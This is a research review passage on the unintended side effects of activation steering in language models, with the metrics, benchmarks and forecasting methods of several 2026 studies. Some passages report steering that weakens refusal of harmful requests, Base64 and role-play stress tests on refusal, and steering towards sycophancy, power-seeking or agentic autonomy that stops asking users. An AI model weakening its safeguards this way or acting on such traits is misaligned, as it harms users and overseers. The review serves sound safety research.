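General ability tests wouldn't reveal that a model steered to hallucinate less had also changed its politics. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for effects of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered each model on one behaviour at a time (refusal, two forms of hallucination or two forms of social bias) using five methods, and measured the rest on 18 datasets in nine groups. They call the unintended change entanglement and compute it as

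E = √[(1/n) Σ (yₛ − y)²]

where y is the score on an off-target dataset before steering, yₛ is the score after, and n is the number of such datasets. Suppose four off-target scores change by 0, 0, +2 and −20 points. The plain average is −4.5, while E is about 10. Squaring gives extra weight to large changes, and gains and losses both count, so they can't cancel as they can in SteerScope's composite. A method that happened to improve every off-target behaviour would also have high entanglement. This suits a study of specificity, but it means that E is not a measure of harm.

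Entanglement was largest for social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation, and for moral and political judgments. It exceeded 10 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5 on the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76 percent. Entanglement on reasoning tests stayed below 2 points throughout. The test format may partly explain this difference, because a judge model read free-text replies for the social behaviours, while most reasoning questions were multiple choice.

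The direction of a side effect often depended on the model. Steering against contradicting the provided text, one form of hallucination, made Gemma-2-2B agree more often with left-leaning statements and Llama-3.1-8B with right-leaning ones. Across all the hallucination experiments, the largest shifts were 28 percent to the left and 25 percent to the right. The conference abstract of *SteeringSafety* gives smaller extremes, 19 and 21 percent, but still in opposite directions. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to what the same steering will do in another. Results were more consistent within the Qwen family, where the methods ranked in roughly the same order in models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

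Siu and colleagues also report the ratio of intended effect to entanglement, which can be high even when steering moves the target score no further than the others. They measure the intended effect as a share of the room left for improvement, but entanglement in percentage points. If steering raises a target score from 90 to 92 percent, it closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so the intended effect is 0.20. If every other score also changes by 2 points, entanglement is 0.02 and the ratio is 10. This probably helps to explain why steering against bias, where the models already scored well, produced ratios as high as 8.4 although it never closed more than a fifth of the gap. For hallucination, only 2 of 15 combinations of method and model had a ratio above 1, and steering made the target behaviour worse in 4 of the 15.

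These results already reflect a limit on side effects. Before choosing a layer and strength, Siu and colleagues discarded every setting with a mean KL divergence above 0.1 nats on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering on refusal and hallucination had a stronger intended effect, but entanglement often more than doubled.

They also tried steering only when a prompt's activations resembled a reference direction. For refusal, this kept the stronger effect and brought entanglement back near its filtered level. It worked less well for bias, because the bias questions looked so much like ordinary instructions that steering also switched on where it wasn't wanted.

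### One strength for every situation

Because a developer can't choose a new steering strength for every prompt, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, picked one strength per method and model on separate calibration data and kept it for every test. They steered models of up to 13 billion parameters on eight behaviours and measured the effect on four sets of general questions. All the questions were multiple-choice. The table gives the average change for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percentage points. CAA is contrastive activation addition. ITI takes its direction from a trained classifier, and PCA from the main axis along which the contrasting activations vary.

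| Method | RACE (reading) | MMLU (knowledge) | OpenBookQA (science) | GLUE (language) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| ITI | −9.6 | −5.3 | −5.4 | +0.4 |
| PCA | −20.4 | −14.4 | −16.3 | +3.6 |

PCA did this damage without much benefit. On the hallucination questions, it lowered the share of answers that matched the target from 58 to 28 percent, while CAA raised it to 84. The losses were much smaller on the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, where PCA's largest was about 4 points. It is hard to tell how much of the damage is due to the method itself, because Ding and colleagues used a multiplier of 1 for CAA and 20 for the others, and the multipliers don't show how large each change was relative to the original activations.

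Ding and colleagues then set three pass marks. First, steering must raise the average probability of the target answer by at least 0.15, to at least 0.70, and meet requirements on accuracy and stability. Second, general ability must fall by no more than 2 points. Third, the probability of the target answer must stay at or above 80 percent of its normal value in the hardest of several stress tests. These tests include role-playing instructions, a different answer format and questions encoded in Base64.

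All three tests were applied to CAA and ITI in four models, with refusal as the target behaviour. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed the first test. CAA passed the second test in all four models, while ITI passed it in none. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the third test.

The single success is weak evidence of robustness. With Base64, the probability of the target answer was close to 0.5 in nearly every case, which is what guessing between two options would give. CAA on Gemma-7B kept 83 percent of its normal value because that value was low to begin with, falling from 0.58 to 0.48. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and kept 66 percent. A method that reaches the 0.70 needed for the first mark and then drops to 0.5 keeps at most 71 percent, so it can't pass both. The score also doesn't subtract the unsteered model's result on the same encoded questions, so the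 drop may mean that the steering failed or that the models couldn't read Base64.

The milder stress tests are more informative. Adding a role to the prompt lowered CAA's score on the hallucination questions from 0.78 to 0.67 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but hardly changed it for Qwen2.5-7B. On the refusal questions, adding a role raised the score for Llama-2-13B-Chat from 0.75 to 0.86.

### General, control and robustness specificity

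Goyal and Daumé studied whether side effects stay small under stress, which is a separate question from whether the intended effect persists. They used four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and divided specificity into three kinds. One of their examples is steering a model to rely on a passage in the prompt when it contradicts what the model learned in training, which is useful when facts have changed.

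General specificity is whether steering preserves unrelated abilities, namely fluent writing, factual knowledge and arithmetic. Control specificity is whether it preserves a related behaviour, which here is answering correctly from memory when the prompt contains no passage. Robustness specificity is whether it preserves that same behaviour under harder conditions, such as when the prompt contains an irrelevant or misleading passage.

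Steering made the models follow the updated passages more often, and it preserved both general abilities and answers from memory. But the steered models were also more easily misled by text unrelated to the question. Steering a model to trust the passage may increase its trust in relevant and irrelevant passages alike. Goyal and Daumé had tried to prevent side effects by adding examples of the behaviour to be preserved to the training data (here, questions without a passage and their original answers), but the weakness remained.

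Their second example was steering models to stop refusing harmless requests. They tested five methods on four models for general specificity. In 19 of the 20 cases, MMLU accuracy changed by between −8 and +3 points. In the remaining case, a vector trained directly on example replies lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy from 62 to 33 percent and its school mathematics score from 19 to 2 percent.

Goyal and Daumé count only the Qwen case as a significant loss of general ability. But three of the other drops in MMLU were 7 or 8 points. With 500 questions, chance alone would usually produce a difference of at most about 6 points between two independent samples, and less when the questions are the same. It seems safer to say that general losses were mostly small than that there were none. Gemma-2-2B scored zero in mathematics even before steering, mainly because it ignored the required answer format,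 so that test couldn't have shown any damage to it.

Ordinary steering can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, even when its general abilities look intact (Goyal and Daumé; Siu and colleagues).

### Why the studies disagree

Some steering methods reportedly do almost no damage. In *Angular Steering* (2025), Vu and Nguyen rotate an activation towards or away from a target direction instead of adding a vector to it, and they report that general language performance held up in several model families. Even if this result is correct, it may not generalize to other methods or tasks.

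Strength is the most obvious source of disagreement. Each of the four recent studies chose it by a different rule.

| Study | Rule for choosing the strength | Off-target result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Highest AxBench score | Average loss of 11 to 12 percent of the range over eleven metrics (A-PSR) |
| Siu and colleagues | Best target score with KL of at most 0.1 | Under 2 points on reasoning, over 10 on social and moral behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B |
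| Ding and colleagues | Strongest target effect | From no clear loss (CAA) to 20 points in reading (PCA) in Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| Goyal and Daumé | Best balance between the target and a neighbouring behaviour | −8 to +3 points on MMLU in 19 of 20 cases |

A rule that considers only the target can select a setting that degrades the model, and the AxBench score allows quite a lot of degradation, as the example of the mediocre reply showed. The other two rules reject or penalise settings with large side effects before the final test begins. Siu and colleagues' comparison with and without the KL filter is the most direct evidence that the choice of rule matters, because the models, methods and datasets stayed the same.

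The side effects also depend on the steering method. A rotation leaves the length of the activation unchanged, which should help keep it within its normal range, but this evidently does not guarantee that the intended effect will outweigh the side effects. Yang and colleagues tested a rotation method called Spherical Steering, though not the related Angular Steering. On the smaller Gemma model, with English instructions, it raised the concept score by only 0.08 points and lowered relevance by 0.16 and fluency by 0.23.

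The reported size of the side effects also depends on the metric. If Siu and colleagues had tested only reasoning, they would have concluded that steering has almost no side effects. Even the same result can be reported in ways that give different impressions. The fall from 62 to 33 percent on MMLU is a loss of 29 percentage points, or 47 percent of the original score. Goyal and Daumé describe the change in relative terms in their text but give it in points in their table.

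The task may be the least appreciated difference. In AxBench and SteerScope, the model has to mention a concept that usually has nothing to do with the instruction. The prompts for this task tell it to do so even when the concept seems out of context, so some loss of relevance is expected. Goyal and Daumé object that specificity has no clear definition in such a set-up. Still, prompting the larger model to do the same task lowered relevance by 0.04 points, so the task can't explain most of the damage from the activation methods.

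Vu and Nguyen steered refusal and emotional tone, which are closer to things a chat model already does. A model can presumably express a familiar behaviour more or less strongly and still answer coherently. It is harder for a model to work the Golden Gate Bridge into a reply about tax law, so a study that steers towards that kind of topic will probably find more damage at the same steering strength.

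## Which other behaviours does steering move, and can this be forecast?

A developer can't work out which behaviours to check from an overall measure of damage. Someone who steers an assistant towards short answers will probably test whether it still explains things well, but may not think to test how it handles a suspicious request. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues steered dozens of behaviours one at a time, measured how the others changed, and tried to use the unsteered model to predict these changes.

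### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, including empathy, use of analogies, persistence in debugging and strictness in refusing requests. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, they computed a vector by contrastive activation addition from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer. For each vector, they used the widest range of strengths over which the text stayed coherent.

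Within that range they used five evenly spaced strengths, from a push against the behaviour to a push towards it. At each strength, the model answered each of 96 prompts four times, giving about 128,000 replies per model across the 67 behaviours. The prompts included coding problems, messages from upset users and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour can change only where it has a chance to appear. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

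For each prompt, they then fitted a straight line to the scores. Suppose a researcher steers initiative at strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the average scores for giving examples are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 10 points per unit of strength, or 0.4 points over the whole range. The average slope over the 96 prompts goes in the cross-effect matrix, in the row for initiative and the column for giving examples. The 0.4 points is the difference between the two extremes, so steering from zero to either extreme would change the score by about half as much.

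Some vectors didn't reliably change their target behaviour, which left 52, 52 and 47 usable rows. On Gemma-3-4B, this still left 3,432 pairs of different behaviours to test. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about 170 apparent side effects. Ong and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter threshold that should keep false alarms to no more than about 5 percent of the reported effects.

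The measurements were fairly repeatable. Matrices built from two separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and the signs of the 100 largest effects almost always agreed. Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, though this control covered only six cases.

The evidence that people would see the same changes is weaker. A second judge model agreed closely with the first (a rank correlation of 0.93). But one author also rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours, by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted. The agreement between these ratings and the judge's met the preset standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

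### Which behaviours move together

Steering had a significant effect in 33 percent of the tested pairs on Gemma-3-4B and in about half on the other two models. A typical steering vector moved 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of its policies raised its initiative by 1.09 points, and steering it towards minimal answers lowered its use of examples by 0.92 points.

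A single pattern of rises and falls in behaviour accounts for about 64 percent of the variance in each matrix. Each steering vector produces this pattern more or less strongly, or in reverse. The pattern runs from terse responses to elaborate ones, in which the model takes more initiative, gives more examples and builds up explanations step by step.

This could happen because many of the 67 scores measure elaboration. However, Ong and colleagues found that the leading pattern in scores of unsteered replies explained only 9 to 10 percent of the variance. The comparison isn't exact, because averaging over 96 prompts removes noise that remains in the scores of single replies. Reply length alone explained at most 19 percent of the variation in the steering effects.

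A developer can't rely on checking verbosity alone, because 43 to 50 percent of the significant effects came mostly from something other than the elaboration pattern. The same was true of the overall effect on four core safety behaviours in the two Gemma models, but in Qwen the elaboration pattern accounted for more than half of that effect.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) reports a similar result for a larger model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Yap ran the model as an agent, which completes tasks by calling tools, and steered five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. All five vectors mainly changed whether the model acted alone or asked the user. Steering towards autonomy cut questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12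 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. Even steering towards deference made the model ask fewer questions.

Part of this overlap comes from how the behaviours are measured. Yap counts a run as autonomous if it contains no question to the user and as deferential if it contains one, so the two scores must move in opposite directions. The vector for risk calibration also reduced questions without increasing other actions, so it may have disrupted the model more than it changed its attitude to risk.

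### Why similar vectors need not have similar effects

When two behaviours affect each other, the sign of the side effect can depend on which one the researcher steers. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly changed the other, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs. When Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts in half at random, 95 to 100 percent of these pairs kept both signs in both halves.

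Researchers often judge whether two steering vectors will interfere by their cosine, which for vectors of length one is the dot product. But the cosine of v_A and v_B is the same as the cosine of v_B and v_A, so it gives the same prediction for both directions of influence. A small example shows how the actual effects can differ:

- The steering vectors are v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1).
- The later layers turn a push v into Wv, where W has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1).
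- Linear probes, which estimate each behaviour from the later activation, use the directions r_A = (1, 0) and r_B = (0, 1).

Steering A produces Wv_A = (1, 0.5), so the probe for B rises by 0.5. Steering B produces Wv_B = (−0.5, 1), so the probe for A falls by 0.5. The cosine between the steering vectors is zero, which would suggest that steering either one has no effect on the other's probe.

Asymmetry only partly explains why cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly. When steering each of two behaviours affects the other with opposite signs, a symmetric measure can still get one of the two signs right. Among pairs with effects in both directions, it could therefore in principle get 87 to 91 percent of the signs right. Yet plain cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variance in held-out side effects, and the best of five variants, chosen after seeing the results, explained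 23 percent. Raj also found only a weak link between cosine similarity and cross-behaviour effects.

As a safety check, some developers compute the cosine similarity between a new steering vector and the refusal direction before using the vector. In the three matrices, the correlations between this cosine and the measured effect on refusal were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, none clearly different from zero. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence that a vector won't affect refusal.

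### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues predict the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j with the same calculation as in the example:

M̂ᵢⱼ = ⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

The brackets denote a dot product. W comes from a regression that uses the activation at the steering layer to predict the activation four or five layers later. Each rⱼ comes from a regression that predicts the judge's score for behaviour j. Both kinds of regression use only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model.

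The forecast still used a little steering data. The regression for W has one setting, how strongly it shrinks its coefficients, which was tuned on the measured side effects of steering other behaviours. Tuning raised the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of a new steering vector from 0.27 to 0.35 with a fixed setting, to 0.35 to 0.39.

They tested the forecast by leaving out one steered behaviour or one measured behaviour at a time. The table gives the range of average rank correlations over the three models, for the 37 to 46 measured behaviours that the probes detected reliably.

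| Method | Needs measured side effects? | New steered behaviour | New measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | No | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Probe without W, ⟨vᵢ, rⱼ⟩ | No | 0.25–0.34 | 0.22–0.29 |
| Forecast with W | Only for tuning | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Copy the most similar measured behaviour | Yes | 0.47–0.52 | 0.32–0.52 |

These correlations are modest, and they fell to 0.16–0.30 across all 67 measured behaviours. The forecast was better at predicting the sign of an effect. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, it got 68 to 78 percent of signs right, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign.

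The cosine did almost as well on this test, with 66 to 75 percent, and the difference could be due to chance. A clearer advantage of the forecast is that it needs only a probe for the measured behaviour, while the cosine needs a steering vector, and some behaviours have no vector that works.

The forecast is less useful for finding the largest side effects, where ranking behaviours by how much they moved under other steering vectors worked better. For the five behaviours ranked highest this way, 42 to 54 percent of the effects were among the largest tenth, compared with 25 to 34 percent for the forecast. Some behaviours evidently move easily whatever the researcher steers. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) similarly reports that the outcome of combining two traits depends on whether the model shows each trait by default.

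Measuring a full matrix takes roughly 180 to 210 GPU-hours per model. A developer who plans to try many vectors on one model could measure it once, then use the averages to choose which behaviours to check and the forecast to predict the signs of the effects.

The probes seem to limit the forecast more than W does. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and gave the probes the real change in activations, the correlation for new steered behaviours was still only 0.33–0.45. It rose to 0.65–0.70 when they refitted the probe directions to the measured effects of other steering vectors. Probes trained on ordinary text may be inaccurate on steered activations because these are off-distribution. The same judge also supplied the scores used to train the probes and test the forecasts, so the forecasts may partly predict the judge's biases.

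*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) made similar forecasts for steering with individual SAE features. Duan tested 300 features in each of four models, measuring how consistent each feature's effect was across texts and how many later features it disturbed relative to its effect on the output. Statistics such as how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary predicted these outcomes better than how often the feature was active.

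The best predictor differed between models. In GPT-2-small, the features Duan chose using the predictions were steadier and disturbed fewer other features. In Pythia-70M, the only reliable improvement was that they were steadier, and in Llama-3.1-8B, the only improvement was that they disturbed fewer others. A forecasting method may therefore work on a new model even though a different statistic predicts best there.

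### Does making vectors orthogonal remove the interference?

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this repair on the Big Five personality traits in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They adjusted the five steering vectors together until every pair had a cosine of almost zero. They then steered each trait up and down, and a judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the absolute difference between the two scores for Llama, first with the original vectors and then with the orthogonal ones.

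| Steered trait | Change in that trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 → 2.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 → 2.9 | 2.9 → 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 → 3.0 | 3.1 → 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 → 3.7 | 2.8 → 3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 → 3.2 | 3.1 → 3.1 |

The largest side effect fell by only about 7 percent on average, and by about 15 percent in Ministral. Bhandari and colleagues also report that the orthogonal vectors made the replies less fluent, but they took the comparison scores from an earlier paper.

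The scores seem to rest on only eight to ten answers each. They are multiples of a tenth, a ninth or an eighth depending on the steered trait, which matches the number of questions the personality inventory asks about that trait. The judge therefore probably scored all five traits from answers to questions about the steered one, so an enthusiastic answer could raise several scores at once. *PERSONA* (2026) found a much smaller side effect without making the vectors orthogonal. Steering towards nervousness raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the score for carelessness, a correlated trait, by 15.4.

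*Behavioral Couplings* provides cleaner evidence because the researchers themselves created the link between behaviours. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about three fictional characters, each with two habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Steering the trained model towards one habit produced the other in up to 60, 90 and 70 percent of replies for the three characters.

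With the overlap correction described earlier, the figures were 70, 80 and 60 percent. The same kind of steering did not produce the untargeted habit in the model without this training. These percentages are the highest across many layers and strengths, so they don't indicate how often the problem would occur at a typical setting. But they show that a learned association can remain after linear overlap is removed. Prompting the trained model to explain science like a rubber duck also made it discourage friendships in 45 percent of replies, so the association doesn't depend on steering.

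Overlap causes a more direct problem when a developer steers two traits at once. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.87, adding both moves the activation 1.87 units along each, while adding one and subtracting the other moves it only 0.13. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, avoid this by writing the part of the activation that lies in the plane of the two vectors as z₁u₁ + z₂u₂, then setting z₁ and z₂ to chosen values instead of adding fixed amounts.

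A test in Llama 2-7B-Chat measured how much one trait's score varied when the strength of another changed. For closely related traits, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems, the average standard deviation fell from 1.51 to 0.83. Most of the improvement seems to come from setting values instead of adding to them. Setting the traits one after the other without correcting for overlap gave 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the one set last, an average of 0.67. Correcting for overlap made the order irrelevant but did not lower this average.

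The method also only partly separated warmth from sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The unsteered model chose the warm answer 61.5 percent of the time. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered it towards warmth and away from sycophancy, this fell to 30 percent with ordinary steering and 43 percent with their method.

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, trained each new vector on activations that earlier vectors had already shifted. They used this method to raise extraversion and neuroticism in Llama-3-8B while lowering agreeableness. All three traits moved further than with independently trained vectors, and perplexity rose from 9.95 to 14.54, compared with 27.16 for the independent vectors. The comparison covers only the three traits they meant to change, so it is evidence about combining vectors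 but not about each vector's side effects.

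## Can side effects be kept within a set limit?

A developer who can't predict every side effect can still decide how much damage is acceptable and look for an intervention that stays within that limit. The developer can keep an ordinary steering vector and find the largest strength that stays within the limit, or change the intervention so that it does less damage for the same effect. Both methods apply the limit only to the abilities that were measured, so other abilities may be damaged more than the limit allows.

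### Choosing a safe strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning. Raj instead used a fixed procedure for contrastive activation addition and tested it on seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The procedure needs a measure of strength that means the same thing in every layer and model. Let m be the average length of the seven behaviour vectors at a layer (Raj rescales each vector to this length), and let r be the average length of the unsteered activations there. The relative strength is

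η = |α| m / r

If m = 5 and r = 50, then α = 2 gives η = 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation. If it is perpendicular to such an activation, it rotates the activation by about 11 degrees and lengthens it by 2 percent.

Raj also uses separate questions to select an intervention and to confirm it. For sycophancy, Raj computes the vector from 900 questions and uses another 300 to choose the layer where the vector moves the behaviour furthest in the two directions combined. Raj then chooses α from nine values between −2 and 2, using the same 300 questions and about 1,500 more from each of three protected benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). Raj uses the last 300 sycophancy questions and a new set of benchmark questions only to confirm the chosen intervention. If it fails on these, Raj records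 the failure and does not choose again.

The choice of strength relies on paired confidence intervals. For each benchmark k, let Lₖ(α) be the lower confidence bound, at the 95 percent level, on the change in accuracy. A strength is allowed under a budget ε only if

minₖ Lₖ(α) ≥ −ε

Suppose steering changes MMLU accuracy by −0.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +0.7. This meets a budget of 3 points but not a budget of 1, because the interval includes losses greater than 1 point. Among the steering strengths that meet the budget, Raj takes the one with the largest effect on the behaviour, or a strength of zero if none helps. Raj calls the largest effects available across budgets the behaviour–capability frontier.

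Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions give 56 cases per budget. An intervention survives if, on the fresh questions, it reliably moves the behaviour the right way and all three lower bounds stay within the budget.

| Budget | Cases with a non-zero strength | Survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

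At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 interventions still moved the behaviour, but only 9 kept the damage on benchmarks within the budget. Over all budgets, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.125 on the questions used for selection and by 0.124 on the fresh ones. The intended effect was therefore much easier to reproduce than the absence of damage.

Some of the failures at 1 point are probably noise. Suppose 75 of 1,500 answers change, with about as many gains as losses. The net loss is close to zero, but the lower bound is about one point below zero, so a harmless intervention can fail. To pass, an intervention must change very few answers or happen to do well on the questions used for selection, and that luck doesn't carry over to fresh questions. Raj acknowledges that the cautious bounds may explain part of the low survival. A developer would need many more questions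 to enforce a 1-point limit.

### Damage outside the protected benchmarks

Raj then tested the interventions chosen under the 3-point limit on abilities that were not used to select them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 percent on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points, more than three times the limit for the protected benchmarks.

Most of the individual GSM8K results are inconclusive. Only 14 of the 56 confidence intervals lie entirely below zero, because the test had just 64 questions. For example, if steering turns 12 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by 11 points, but the interval runs from about −23 to +1. The average over all cases is stronger evidence, but it still depends on which questions Raj drew, because every case used the same 64.

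Steering may lower mathematics scores more because the model must write out a solution, while on the protected benchmarks it only has to choose among given answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and steering lowers the chance of getting each one right from 98 to 97 percent. The chance of a fully correct solution then falls from 82 to 74 percent, while accuracy on a test that needs only one prediction would fall by one point.

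In free writing, steered models also sometimes failed to end their replies, which multiple-choice tests can't detect. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 towards hallucination at the 3-point budget, 5 of 24 replies had not ended after 4,096 tokens. When Raj steered it away from refusing, 7 of 24 had not.

The rise in loss on Wikipedia text had a rank correlation of 0.82 with η, and the drop in accuracy on GSM8K had a correlation of 0.57. So among interventions chosen under the same budget, the stronger ones still tended to do more damage elsewhere. This is a reason to use the weakest strength that achieves the purpose, whereas Raj's rule picks the allowed strength with the largest effect.

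Raj also tested whether the cosine between two steering vectors predicts how much steering one behaviour will change another. With η fixed at 0.2, Raj measured every ordered pair of the seven behaviours at seven depths in each model, for a total of 1,176 measurements. The rank correlation between the cosine and the change in the other behaviour was 0.29. When Raj compared only their absolute values, the correlation was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. The cosine therefore weakly predicts the direction of a side effect but is not useful for predicting its size.

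Depth mattered more, with an average change in other behaviours of 0.036 at 42 percent of the way through the model but only 0.006 to 0.016 at the other six depths. In three of the four models, steering worked best at layers between 35 and 52 percent of the way through. Choosing a layer only for its effect on the target may therefore also select one where side effects are largest. Raj's procedure can't avoid this because it uses the benchmarks only after fixing the layer.

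### Limiting KL instead of accuracy

A limit on KL divergence needs no benchmark questions, and a program can enforce it while the model writes. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, and picks the largest candidate steering strength that keeps the KL divergence between them below a threshold.

A per-token limit can still allow a large change over a whole reply, because the KL between whole replies is the sum of the expected KL at each token. A limit of 0.05 nats per token allows up to 10 nats over 200 tokens. KL also measures the intended change, so the limit weakens steering where it would change the output most.

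A low KL on ordinary instructions does not prevent changes in other behaviours either. Social and moral behaviour still changed under Siu and colleagues' KL filter.

### Finding a less damaging change

An activation can reach the same alignment with a target direction in many ways, and some of them may disturb the model less than others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a method called COAST that searches for the least damaging one. They scale the activation h and the target direction d to length one, then look for a new activation x, also of length one, with d·x = k, where k is the desired alignment. Among all such activations, COAST tries to minimise the collateral damage

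(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

In the basic definition, Σ is the average of ffᵀ over all features f other than the target, and the formula gives the average squared change in the strengths of those features. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues use ordinary activations h instead, averaging hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. They then rescale Σ so that the largest value the formula gives for a shift of length 1 is 1. The formula therefore gives a high value to a shift along a direction in which ordinary activations tend to be large.

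Suppose activations have three numbers and

Σ = diag(0.1, 1, 0.1)

so that a shift in the second number costs ten times as much as an equal shift in the first or third. Let h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), d = (1, 0, 0) and k = 0.6. The simplest solution is to rotate h straight towards d, a method called Slerp, which gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and a damage of 0.053. The cheapest solution is about (0.6, 0.57, 0.56), with a damage of 0.043. It is slightly farther from h, but it leaves the expensive second number almost unchanged. In both cases 0.036 of the damage comes from the move along d itself, which no choice of x can avoid.

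Nguyen and colleagues save time by taking only one step from the Slerp solution towards the optimal one. In the example, a step of the size they use achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement. Real models generated text 1 to 4 percent more slowly with COAST than without steering.

They compared COAST with Slerp on six benchmarks, using four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and averaged the results over a range of alignments. Σ came from general web text, so the method was not tuned to any of these benchmarks and the comparison is a fair test of untargeted abilities.

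| Model | Average accuracy, Slerp → COAST | GSM8K, Slerp → COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10 → 60.43 | 60.29 → 62.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95 → 65.70 | 67.65 → 68.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88 → 72.17 | 83.39 → 85.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41 → 71.39 | 61.74 → 62.03 |

COAST scored higher in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, about as many as expected by chance. In mathematics, however, it scored higher in all four models. This is encouraging because Raj found the largest loss in mathematics, but each benchmark had only 100 questions and the paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences.

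Nguyen and colleagues also report that their damage score predicts lost accuracy, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks in Qwen2.5-14B. However, the points they compare differ in steering strength. Stronger steering both increases the damage score and lowers accuracy, so the length of the shift alone might predict accuracy just as well. The comparison with Slerp is a better test of whether weighting by Σ helps, and the benefit there was small.

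One possible reason is that Σ describes how activations vary, not how strongly the output depends on them. COAST will protect a direction in which activations are large even if later layers don't use it, and will treat a shift along a direction in which activations are usually small as minor even if later layers are very sensitive to it.

### Steering only when it is needed

Conditional steering leaves the vector alone and restricts when it acts. The update becomes

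h′ = h + α g(h) v

where the gate g(h) lies between 0 and 1. In conditional activation steering (CAST), as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes it, the researcher computes a condition vector for the kind of prompt that calls for steering, as well as the usual vector for the behaviour. The gate is 1 if the cosine between the activation and the condition vector exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A related method, DSAS, uses the output of a trained classifier as the gate, so the strength can vary smoothly.

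A gate prevents side effects only on prompts where it stays closed. Suppose it opens on 10 percent of ordinary prompts, and steering lowers accuracy on those prompts by 20 points. Average accuracy falls by only 2 points, which is within a 3-point limit, but users whose prompts open the gate get a much less accurate model. How often the gate opens and how the model performs when it does are therefore both worth reporting.

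Siu and colleagues ran the broadest test of untargeted behaviours, using a CAST-style gate. The gate worked well for refusal but less well for bias. For hallucination, gated steering was usually the most effective setting and added only a little entanglement.

Gating the steering didn't remove its side effects. When Siu and colleagues used gated steering to keep Llama-3.1-8B from contradicting the provided text, the model still became more willing to comply with harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgments. Gated steering against bias also sharply lowered accuracy on questions about passages that contradict themselves. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one form of bias could rise as the other fell.

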